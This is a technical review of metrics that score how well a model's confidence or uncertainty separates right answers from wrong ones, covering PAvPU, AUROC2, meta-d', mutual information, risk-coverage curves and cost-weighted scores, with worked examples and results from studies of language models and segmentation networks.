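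Results for some other GPT models, including the newer gpt-5.5, use AUROC2 rather than d'type2. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave five models the same 108 forced-choice medical questions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.713 | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.944 | 0.873 |
| gpt-5 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.963 | 0.786 |
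| gpt-5.5 | 1.000 | undefined |

The least accurate model was also the worst at separating its right and wrong answers, but the other models rank differently on accuracy and separation. The comparison among those models is weak because it rests on few errors: an accuracy of 0.944 means six errors, and 0.963 means four. GPT-5.5 made no errors, although its average confidence was only 0.786. Without errors to compare with its correct answers, its AUROC2 is undefined, and its uncertainty sensitivity, Youden's index and d'type2 would be too. AvU would be defined, but its baseline would be 1, so flagging any answer could only lower the score. As the paper concludes, testing stronger models requires harder questions.

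### Thresholds that flag half of the answers

When an evaluator sets the threshold at the median uncertainty, about half of the answers are flagged as uncertain, so high accuracy limits the score. Suppose a network labels 95% of its patches correctly. In the best case, the flagged half includes all of the wrong patches, which make up 5% of the total. The rest of that half, 45% of the total, is correct and counts as false alarms. The unflagged half is all correct, so PAvPU is 0.50 + 0.05, or 0.55.

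In general, the accurate-certain patches can make up at most half of the total, because only half are certain, and the inaccurate-uncertain ones can't exceed the error rate. For a network that is right at least half of the time, this gives:

PAvPU ≤ 0.5 + error rate

Under the median rule, more accurate networks have a lower maximum score. A network with 70% accuracy can reach 0.80, while a perfect network always gets exactly 0.50, which is also what random flags would give. If a network never flags, however, its score rises with accuracy. A PAvPU of 0.60 could therefore be the best possible result or a very poor one, depending on the threshold rule.

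In *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026) found that more accurate labelling does not always raise PAvPU. They studied networks that label points in laser scans of landscapes and streets. Their uncertainty estimate measures how unusual the shape around a point is compared with the training data. They calculated it before training any network, so each point had the same uncertainty for every network they compared.

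They then trained some networks with this estimate as an extra input, and others with a loss function that gave uncertain points less weight. The networks improved at labelling, but PAvPU rose in only half of the comparisons. This may be because the flags stayed in the same places, so a patch that a network began to label correctly raised PAvPU if it was unflagged and lowered it if it was flagged. Better labels in the unfamiliar parts of a scan, which are probably the most valuable, therefore reduced the score.

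### Rare classes

Ma, Rai and colleagues criticised PAvPU on similar grounds in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024). One of their three objections is that the metric depends on accuracy, so even random uncertainty values produce some accurate-certain patches, and their number differs between networks.

Another objection is that PAvPU considers only whether the network's top choice is right, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes. They suggest also checking whether the right class is among the network's top few choices. This could help explain why a network is uncertain, but the objection is a weaker reason to reject PAvPU, because someone relying on the labels needs to know whether the top choice is wrong.

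Ma and colleagues' remaining objection concerns class imbalance. Street photographs contain far more road than pedestrians, and networks tend to be much more uncertain about rare classes, so a single threshold may mostly separate common classes from rare ones. When that happens, they argue, PAvPU encourages bad predictions for the rare classes.

A network's PAvPU can fall when its accuracy improves. For example, a test set of 1,000 patches might have 900 that show road and 100 that show pedestrians. One network labels all the road patches correctly and with certainty. It is uncertain about every pedestrian patch and gets 60 of them wrong, so its PAvPU is (900 + 60) / 1,000, or 0.96. A better network performs the same on road and is still uncertain about every pedestrian patch, but gets only 20 of them wrong. Its PAvPU is lower, at 0.92, because the metric gives no credit for the 40 additional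 pedestrian patches that it labels correctly but with uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each class. In their comparison of two networks, DeepLabV3+ had the better overall PAvPU, 0.686 against 0.678 for APCNet. But taking the classes in their usual Cityscapes order, APCNet did better on people, 0.807 against 0.785. The difference is small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the result illustrates the recommendation but is weak evidence of which network is safer around pedestrians.

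### PAvPU Surplus

To remove the influence of accuracy, Ma and colleagues propose a second score, PAvPU Surplus. It asks how much more often a patch is accurate when the network is certain than it is overall, and how much more often a patch is inaccurate when the network is uncertain:

Surplus = [p(accurate | certain) − p(accurate)] × p(certain) / s + [p(inaccurate | uncertain) − p(inaccurate)] × p(uncertain) / s

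s = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

Here s is the standard deviation of correctness, with each patch coded as 1 or 0. For the running example, s is 0.40. The first term is (0.923 − 0.80) × 0.78 / 0.40, or 0.24, and the second is also 0.24, for a surplus of 0.48. The two terms are always equal, and the formula simplifies to:

Surplus = 2 × φ × √(p(certain) × p(uncertain))

Random flags have an expected surplus of zero, so the score corrects for chance. Ma and colleagues keep the square root because they think flags that are nearly always on or off are of little use, even when they correlate well with errors.

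The surplus still depends on accuracy, however. Substituting sensitivity and specificity into the formula gives:

Surplus = 2 × J × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

If the running example keeps its Youden's index of 0.60, its surplus is 0.48 at 80% accuracy, 0.26 at 95% and 0.12 at 99%. Even a model that flagged every error and nothing else would have a surplus of only 0.44 at 95% accuracy.

The paper justifies dividing by s partly on the grounds that an easier task has a larger standard deviation in accuracy. This is correct if the task is finding inaccurate pixels, which the preceding sentences discuss, because they are harder to find when there are few of them. If the task is labelling the image, it is wrong for any network that is right more than half of the time, because the standard deviation is greatest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.50, and falls to 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. Dividing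 by s also removes only part of accuracy's effect on the score. Dividing by s² would have removed all of it and given twice Youden's index.

Ma and colleagues tested eight networks on Cityscapes. They measured labelling performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes:

| Network | PAvPU Surplus | PAvPU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
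| PSANet | 0.310 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| DMNet | 0.297 | 0.719 | 0.742 |
| ANN | 0.283 | 0.686 | 0.741 |
| APCNet | 0.282 | 0.678 | 0.742 |
| CCNet | 0.274 | 0.684 | 0.739 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.264 | 0.686 | 0.766 |
| DeepLabV3 | 0.256 | 0.660 | 0.766 |
| DANet | 0.252 | 0.644 | 0.756 |

They conclude that the surplus complements PAvPU by removing its dependence on accuracy, but their results give this little support. The two scores rank the networks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, and the surplus correlates more strongly with mIoU (−0.88) than PAvPU does (−0.71). Eight networks are too few for much confidence in these figures, and networks that label better may really have worse uncertainty estimates. But the formula alone would produce a negative relationship even if all the networks had the same Youden's index.

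The published scores also seem inconsistent with the paper's stated threshold, the median. If half of the patches had been uncertain, the surplus would have to be at least twice the amount by which PAvPU exceeds 0.5. For PSANet that minimum is 0.46, but the published value is 0.31, and the other seven networks also fall short of their minimums. The median may have come from a different set of values, such as single pixels, or the scores may be averages over images.

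The surplus is most useful for patches on the edges of objects, which contain more than one class. These patches had the highest PAvPU of any category in both networks with published class results, 0.847 for APCNet and 0.855 for DeepLabV3+. Their surpluses were −0.004 and −0.008, so the uncertainty flags gave practically no information about which patches were wrong. Chance alone can produce such a high PAvPU. If 92% of the edge patches were inaccurate and 92% were uncertain, independently of each other, PAvPU would be 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.85. It would be the same if 92% were accurate and 92% were certain.

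Ma and colleagues treat a negative surplus as a sign that PAvPU is meaningless for those patches. Values this close to zero are better read as no relationship than as a harmful one, and they depend somewhat on patch size. Widening the patches from 3 pixels to 5 and 7 raised the surplus for DeepLabV3+ at the edges to 0.034 and 0.073, and lowered PAvPU to 0.839 and 0.805.

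## Measures that use the whole range of confidence

A single threshold discards much of the information in a confidence score. Measures that use every possible threshold keep more of it. They also let evaluators compare models without first choosing a threshold or deciding how many answers a user can check. The most common is the area under the type 2 ROC curve (AUROC2).

### Building a type 2 ROC curve

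Suppose a model gave three correct answers a confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.4. With a threshold above 0.9, all five count as uncertain. As the threshold falls, the answers become certain one at a time, and each step produces a new two-by-two table:

| Lowest confidence that counts as certain | n_ac | n_au | n_ic | n_iu | Share of correct answers certain | Share of wrong answers certain | AvU |
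|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of correct answers that are certain against the share of wrong answers that are certain. These shares are uncertainty specificity and 1 minus uncertainty sensitivity, so each row of the table is one point on the curve. The curve is 2/3 high over the left half of the graph and 1 high over the right half, so the area beneath it is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1, or 5/6.

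Counting pairs gives the same result. Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two wrong ones makes six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, and in the sixth it has 0.6 against 0.7 for the wrong answer. A tie counts as half, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence has an area of 0.5.

For the same five answers, AvU ranges from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the threshold. The area combines the results from all thresholds into a single number.

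A model that reports only yes or no gives one point between the corners. If straight lines join this point to the corners, the area under them is (1 + J) / 2, where J is Youden's index. For the imaginary model with 1,000 answers, it is 0.80. This area is not directly comparable with one from graded confidence, because the model may be able to rank its answers more finely than two categories allow.

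### What the area leaves out

The area depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. The area is a perfect 1, but a user who takes 99% at face value will trust every wrong answer.

Conversely, confidence levels can improve greatly while the area stays the same. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually filling in a hidden sequence instead of writing one token after another. On mathematics problems with some letters swapped, the model got 37% right with an average confidence of 98%. Recalibration reduced ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 but left the area at 0.575. Improving the order required another signal. A small classifier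 that read the model's internal state raised the area to 0.665, and comparing ten further answers to each question raised it to 0.842.

A user also can't tell from the area where to put the threshold. In the five-answer example, a threshold of 0.8 catches both errors with one false alarm, and a threshold of 0.6 catches one error with no false alarms. The better choice depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which the area doesn't take into account.

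### Type 1 and type 2 judgments

The type 2 ROC curve comes from psychology. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a striped patch tilts left or right (the type 1 judgment) and then rates their confidence in that decision (the type 2 judgment). If the ratings run from 1 to 4, the researcher first counts 2 to 4 as confident, then 3 and 4, then only 4. Each split gives a point on the curve. Fleming and Lau prefer the area under the curve to d'type2 because it does not assume that confidence follows normal distributions.

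However, the area tends to rise when the first task gets easier. Psychologists developed another measure, meta-d', to take this into account. It starts from d', the person's ability to tell left from right:

d' = Φ⁻¹(share of right-tilted patches called right) − Φ⁻¹(share of left-tilted patches called right)

If these shares are 84% and 16%, d' is about 2. Signal detection theory then predicts the confidence ratings of an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind each decision to judge whether it was right. Meta-d' is the value of d' at which an ideal observer would produce the ratings the person actually gave. If meta-d' is 1.4, the ratio meta-d'/d' is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating.

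*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each task had 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so no model used all of its evidence.

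Across models and tasks, AUROC2 had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. Mistral's ratio on speech and writing was higher than DeepSeek's on positive and negative sentences, but its AUROC2 was lower because its task was harder for it. Someone choosing which answers to trust would still prefer the higher AUROC2, while the ratio is more relevant to whether a model uses its evidence well.

Meta-d' does not suit open-ended questions. A model asked where an author was born does not choose between two alternatives, so there is no d' to compare meta-d' with. An evaluator could treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but d' and meta-d' would then both come from the same table of correctness and confidence. Cacioli explains that this forces their ratio close to 1 however well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. An earlier version of Cacioli's study calculated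 the ratio this way, and its values mainly reflected whether confidence varied more among correct or among wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

### How much confidence reveals about correctness

Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, that needs neither a two-choice task nor normal distributions. It uses mutual information, here the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Dividing by the initial uncertainty gives the share removed:

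Normalised information = [H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)] / H(correct)

H is entropy, measured in bits. The imaginary model gets 80% of its 1,000 answers right, so the initial entropy is 0.722 bits. The entropy is 0.391 bits among the 780 certain answers, of which 92.3% are right, and 0.946 bits among the 220 flagged answers, of which 36.4% are right. The weighted average is 0.78 × 0.391 + 0.22 × 0.946 = 0.513 bits, so the flags remove 0.209 bits, or 29% of the uncertainty.

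Dayan does the same calculation for a person who judged the tilt of striped patches and was right on 855 of 998 trials. The person was right on 415 of 420 trials when their confidence was high and 440 of 578 when it was low. Knowing their confidence removes 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a judgment was right, or 16%.

Mutual information does not depend on what the confidence labels mean. A model that reported certainty on all its wrong answers and doubt on all its right ones would score a perfect 1, even though a user who believed its reports would accept only errors. Dayan also points out that the result depends on how the researcher groups confidence scores. For one simulated observer, moving the boundaries between four groups changed the information from 0.10 to 0.12 bits.

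With few answers, estimates of mutual information are usually too high, because even unrelated data show some association by chance. Cacioli corrected for this by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the mutual information that remained.

Normalised information still depends on accuracy, even after dividing by the initial entropy. With sensitivity fixed at 0.70 and specificity at 0.90, the imaginary model's normalised information is 0.29 at 80% accuracy, 0.24 at 95% and 0.18 at 99%. This is a smaller drop than kappa's, but it still makes models with very different accuracies hard to compare.

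### Cacioli's study of four open models

Cacioli tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. Unlike the base model, the Instruct models had further training to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at each of seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of each token more random. Confidence was the average log-probability per token.

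The results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0 were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Normalised information (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 Base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 (0.282 to 0.322) |
| Mistral | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 (0.189 to 0.226) |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 (0.244 to 0.284) |
| Gemma-2 | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 (0.135 to 0.170) |

The most informative confidence scores removed about twice as much uncertainty as the least informative. AUROC2 and the newer measure, normalised information, ranked the models in the same order on both sets of questions.

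In the study's results for Natural Questions, Mistral's normalised information was 0.085, lower than Gemma's 0.108. This contradicts the study's claim that Gemma had the least informative confidence on both sets.

Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but barely affected how informative confidence was for Mistral, Gemma and Llama-3 Instruct, whose normalised information varied by no more than 0.027 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. For Llama-3 Base, normalised information varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

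The subject of the question also mattered. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models, with values from 0.079 for Gemma to 0.256 for Llama-3 Base. It was most informative on sports for Llama-3 Instruct and on popular culture for the other three. A threshold that works for questions about films may therefore miss many more errors on questions about physics.

Models with similar areas can also differ at particular thresholds. The areas for Llama-3 Base and Llama-3 Instruct differ by only 0.014. But according to Cacioli's fits, which do not assume equal spreads, a threshold that flags 10% of correct answers would flag about 61% of the base model's errors and only 50% of Instruct's. A threshold that flags 90% of errors would leave slightly more of Instruct's correct answers unflagged, 55% against 54%. The base model would therefore better suit a user who can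 tolerate few false alarms.

### Gains from abstention

A model that abstains when its confidence is low should be right more often on the questions it answers. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3 Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3 Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. The four models ranked in the same order by accuracy gain as by normalised information.

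The match between the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would agree completely about 4% of the time (1 in 24). These rankings are also not independent, since both come from the same confidence scores and grades. A model's accuracy also limits how much it can gain. Gemma was wrong on 37.3% of the questions, so it could gain at most 37.3 points, whereas Llama-3 Base could gain 47.8. As a share of the possible gain, Llama-3 Instruct (59%) did better than Llama-3 Base (55%), and Gemma (47%) was still behind both.

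### A finding that regrading overturned

Earlier versions of the study reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, and on TriviaQA the two rankings were exact opposites. That result depended heavily on the automated grader, which accepted an answer only if it matched a reference answer exactly or was spelled very similarly. It therefore rejected many correct answers given in a full sentence. It rejected 53% of the answers that humans graded as correct for one model, and 26% for another.

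Cacioli then also accepted as correct any answer that contained a reference answer. Agreement with the human grades rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its normalised information fell from 0.328, the highest of the four, to 0.206, the third highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions.

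Mistral's confidence may have looked so informative because answer length affected both the grades and the confidence scores, the problem that Ilia and Aziz describe. Some of this problem remains with the new grader. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences between the four models are not reliable.

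Four small models with compressed weights also can't show how accuracy and error recognition are related in general, but the study is better evidence that the two don't always change together. Two of its main comparisons, between subjects and between temperatures, used the same model on both sides, so differences in writing style are less likely to affect them.

### Larger models

In a second study, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AUROC2 ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, about chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied and professional subjects (average AUROC2 of 0.750) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662).

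A model's overall area can be high even when its confidence is useless in one subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an area of 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied subjects, but 0.485 on natural science. But results for single models are often imprecise, because half of the combinations of model and subject had 20 errors or fewer.

The study also compared newer models with their predecessors on the same questions. AUROC2 rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model corrected 83% of the errors that the older one had made with a confidence of at least 70, but its confidence in the errors that remained was about the same. AUROC2 also rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of its predecessor's errors at that confidence level, but average confidence in the remaining ones fell from 89 to 81. AUROC2 cannot distinguish the Gemma improvement,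 which came mainly from making fewer confident errors, from the Claude improvement, which came partly from lower confidence in the errors that remained.

Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their areas under the curve on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero. The tests used different questions as well as different ways of reporting confidence, so the cause is unclear, but a good result with stated percentages is poor evidence that a model will withdraw its wrong answers.

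### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, or 1 minus the accuracy when certain. The abstention test keeps the more confident half of the answers, so it gives the point on the curve at 50% coverage.

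In the five-answer example, the order from most to least confident is correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong. The error rates after one to five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates the area under the curve as the average of these rates, which is 0.197. Lower is better, and the best possible order would give 0.13. Unlike AUROC2, this area also depends on how many answers are wrong, because when the model makes fewer errors, the user accepts fewer wrong answers at any coverage.

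Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If the most confident answer is wrong, it counts in the error rate at every coverage, and at low coverage there are few other answers to dilute it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the area as a weighted error rate in which each error has weight ln(1/q), where q is the share of answers with higher confidence. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in 500th place.

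The area can therefore favour a model that is less accurate and worse at recognising its errors. Two imaginary models, P and Q, each give ten answers, ranked from most to least confident:

| Model | Places of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Area under risk-coverage curve | Area under generalized curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 9, 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.200 |

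Q has the better area under the ordinary curve, although it makes more errors and its confidence separates those errors from its correct answers no better than chance.

Traub and colleagues propose to replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by all answers instead of only the accepted ones. In terms of the four counts, it is n_ic / n. The area under the new curve is:

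AUGRC = (1 − AUROC2) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the five answers, the measure is 1/6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.12. It improves whenever accuracy or AUROC2 rises and the other stays the same. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that, of two random answers, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. The formula gives half of that probability, but this does not affect comparisons.

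They compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six collections of images. On five of the six, switching to the new area changed which methods were in the top three. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one method scored better than another under the old area despite having lower accuracy and ranking its answers worse. This was caused by a few confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. The old area can therefore magnify grading mistakes on answers where the model was confident and possibly right.

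The objection is convincing for comparing methods in general, but less so for a user who will accept only a few answers. A user who accepts only the three most confident answers gets one error from P and none from Q, so Q is better for that user. Such a user would learn more from the error rate at that coverage than from either area.

The area under the risk-coverage curve and AUROC2 both treat all errors as equally serious when answers are scored as right or wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same places in their confidence rankings have the same area under the risk-coverage curve, even if one system's errors are far more serious. The same is true of AUROC2. Generalized risk can add up the seriousness of the errors instead of counting them, if the evaluator knows how serious each one is.

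## What the scores reward and penalise

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score (AvU) rewards right answers that the model doesn't flag as uncertain and wrong answers that it does. If an answer has probability p of being right, it adds p to the expected number of rewarded answers when unflagged and 1 − p when flagged. Flagging an answer therefore raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

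### The cost of a missed error

AvU has this 50% cut because it counts a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad. Other costs lead to a different rule. Let a be the cost of a false alarm, b the cost of a missed error, and w the probability that the answer is wrong. Flagging the answer has an expected cost of (1 − w) × a, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of w × b. The flag is worthwhile when w × b is greater than (1 − w) × a, or:

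w > a / (a + b)

| Cost of a false alarm to a missed error | Flag when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (AvU) | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 | 1% |

Checking a wrong answer takes effort too, so b should be the harm of the error minus the effort of checking. The rule also assumes that the user finds the error when they check.

Under AvU, a well-calibrated model that is at least 50% sure of every answer can't expect to gain from any flag. Take an imaginary model that answers 1,000 questions. It is 95% sure of 500 answers, 80% sure of 300 and 60% sure of 200, and it is right exactly that often in each group:

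| Answers flagged | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | AvU | Total cost at 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 165 | 0 | 0.835 | 1,650 |
| The 200 least certain | 80 | 85 | 120 | 0.795 | 970 |
| The 500 least certain | 140 | 25 | 360 | 0.615 | 610 |
| All | 165 | 0 | 835 | 0.165 | 835 |

AvU is highest when the model flags nothing, but that is the worst choice for a user who considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm. That user does best with 500 flags, which is consistent with the rule because the 9% cut lies between the 5% and 20% chances of error.

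This affects every two-class classifier, because the class it chooses always has a probability of at least 50%. If the COVID-19 networks that Asgharnezhad and colleagues tested had been perfectly calibrated, no threshold could have given them a better expected AvU than flagging nothing. Flagging can still raise the AvU of a miscalibrated model, for example when it flags the answers it gives with 60% confidence and only 40% of them are right.

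The cost ratio can also reverse a ranking of real models. The table below uses the TriviaQA results of Park and colleagues, converted to numbers per 1,000 questions:

| Model | False alarms | Missed errors | Cost at 1 to 1 | Cost at 1 to 10 | Cost at 1 to 10 without flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 40 | 113 | 153 | 1,170 | 1,480 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 65 | 93 | 678 | 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146 | 36 | 182 | 506 | 680 |

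When a false flag and a missed error count equally, Claude ranks last of the three models, as it does on AvU. When a missed error counts ten times as much as a false flag, Claude ranks first, and all three models do better with their flags than they would by never flagging, although all three had an AvU below their never-flagging baseline.

### Correct answers that the model doubted

Mukhoti and Gal start from the premise that an unconfident prediction may or may not be accurate. Two of their scores, accuracy when certain and uncertainty sensitivity, fit this premise because neither includes n_au, the number of accurate but uncertain predictions. PAvPU fits it less well because n_au is in its denominator, so every such prediction lowers the score.

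Dropping n_au from the denominator would not solve the problem, because the score would become (n_ac + n_iu) / (n_ac + n_ic + n_iu) and a model could get a perfect 1 by flagging every answer. False alarms therefore need some penalty, but the premise gives no reason to penalise them as heavily as missed errors.

Judging doubt by the outcome also penalises justified doubt. A model that is 60% sure of each of its answers has good reason to flag them as uncertain, but three in five will still be correct, and AvU counts the flags on those answers as failures. Over many answers, this is a reasonable way to count the user's wasted checks, but a poor way to decide whether the model should have been uncertain.

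Ambiguous questions can also make a model uncertain for reasons that have little to do with missing knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be answered "anagram" or "dyslexia". A model that knows both answers may divide its probability between them and look uncertain, even though either would be marked correct.

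In a test of six uncertainty measures on five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the models made few errors on clear questions when uncertainty was low and many when it was high. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was low or high. An uncertainty threshold that works on clear questions would therefore flag errors much less reliably on ambiguous ones.

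Staliūnaitė and colleagues then trained a small network to predict errors from the uncertainty measures, with and without an estimate of how ambiguous each question was. They scored it by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the answers the network rates riskiest works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it removes all the errors first. For Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy, the ambiguity estimate raised the ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, whose questions people labelled as ambiguous or clear, and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the network had all six uncertainty measures, the estimate added only 0.02 to 0.03.

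Some of these gains probably did not come from ambiguity. With one of the weaker measures on TriviaQA, the estimate raised the ratio from 0.20 to 0.57, but the ambiguity labels themselves left it at 0.20. The study suggests that a graded estimate holds more useful information than a yes-or-no label. But the estimate came from a second network that took uncertainty measures as input, so it may have contained other information about errors. The TriviaQA labels also came from a language model. The AmbigQA result is more convincing because human labels alone raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.47.

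One of the study's examples shows why a flag on a correct answer can still help. A model asked how many levels Pac-Man has could correctly answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The error predictor estimated a 74% chance of a mistake from semantic entropy alone, and zero when it also used the ambiguity estimate. A grader who accepts both answers would call a flag here a false alarm, but someone who wanted the other number would find it useful. A model that gave both interpretations would help more than one that only reported doubt.

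The models were less accurate on ambiguous questions than on clear ones in both AmbigQA and TriviaQA, even though any of several answers counted as correct. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, accuracy was 68% on ambiguous questions and 76% on clear ones. Some of the uncertainty flags on ambiguous questions therefore signal likely errors, not just ambiguity.

### Scores with other costs

The simplest alternative to AvU is to add up the penalties for two kinds of mistake: a for each accurate answer flagged as uncertain, and b for each inaccurate answer marked certain. When the right penalties are unknown, the four counts still determine the range of b/a in which the flags are worth using. Following the flags gives a lower total penalty than ignoring them if b/a is greater than n_au / n_iu, and a lower total penalty than checking every answer if b/a is less than n_ac / n_ic.

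For the running example, with counts of 720, 80, 60 and 140, these limits are 80/140 (0.57) and 720/60 (12). A user who considers a missed error 5 times as bad as a false alarm should follow the flags. One who considers it 20 times as bad should check everything, because missing the 60 errors among the unflagged answers would be worse than making the 720 extra checks.

The reconstructed counts for the chest X-ray ensemble (97, 28, 1 and 5) give a range from 5.6 to 97. A hospital would probably consider a missed wrong diagnosis more than six times as bad as an unnecessary second opinion, so the flags would be worth following despite an AvU far below the baseline. The upper limit is very uncertain because it depends on a single unflagged error.

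*RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a weighted score for reward models, which rate a language model's responses during training. Such a model sees two responses to the same prompt and should give the higher rating to the one people preferred. It also gives a range for each rating, and a prediction counts as certain if the two ranges don't overlap. The ranking score combines the resulting counts:

RS = n_ac / (n_accurate + α × n_inaccurate) − n_ic / (n_inaccurate + α × n_accurate)

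The evaluator chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the score is Youden's index, which is 0.60 in the running example. At α = 1 it is (n_ac − n_ic) / n, the average over all answers when a certain answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and a flagged answer scores 0. In the running example this is 0.66.

*RewardUQ* uses examples with 110 predictions to show that very different models can get the same score at either extreme of α. At α = 0, a model with 10 errors and another with 5 both score 0.2, because each is certain on 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. At α = 1, a model with 100 correct predictions and another with only 48 both score 0.35, because each has 40 accurate-certain predictions and 2 inaccurate-certain ones, and the score doesn't depend on whether the uncertain predictions were right.

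The paper settles on α = 0.2 as a balance between confidence and accuracy. This choice also sets a price for missed errors, which the paper does not work out. If flags don't change the predictions themselves, a flag raises the expected score when:

w > (error rate + α × accuracy) / (1 + α)

At α = 0 the cut is the model's own error rate, so flagging any answer that is riskier than the model's average raises the score. At α = 1 the cut is 50%, as with AvU. At α = 0.2 it is 30% for a model with 80% accuracy and 20% for one with 95%, so a missed error counts 2.3 times as much as a false alarm for the first model and 4 times as much for the second. For a user, how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm does not usually depend on the model's accuracy in this way, so the score is better suited to ranking methods in general than to deciding whether to use a particular model.

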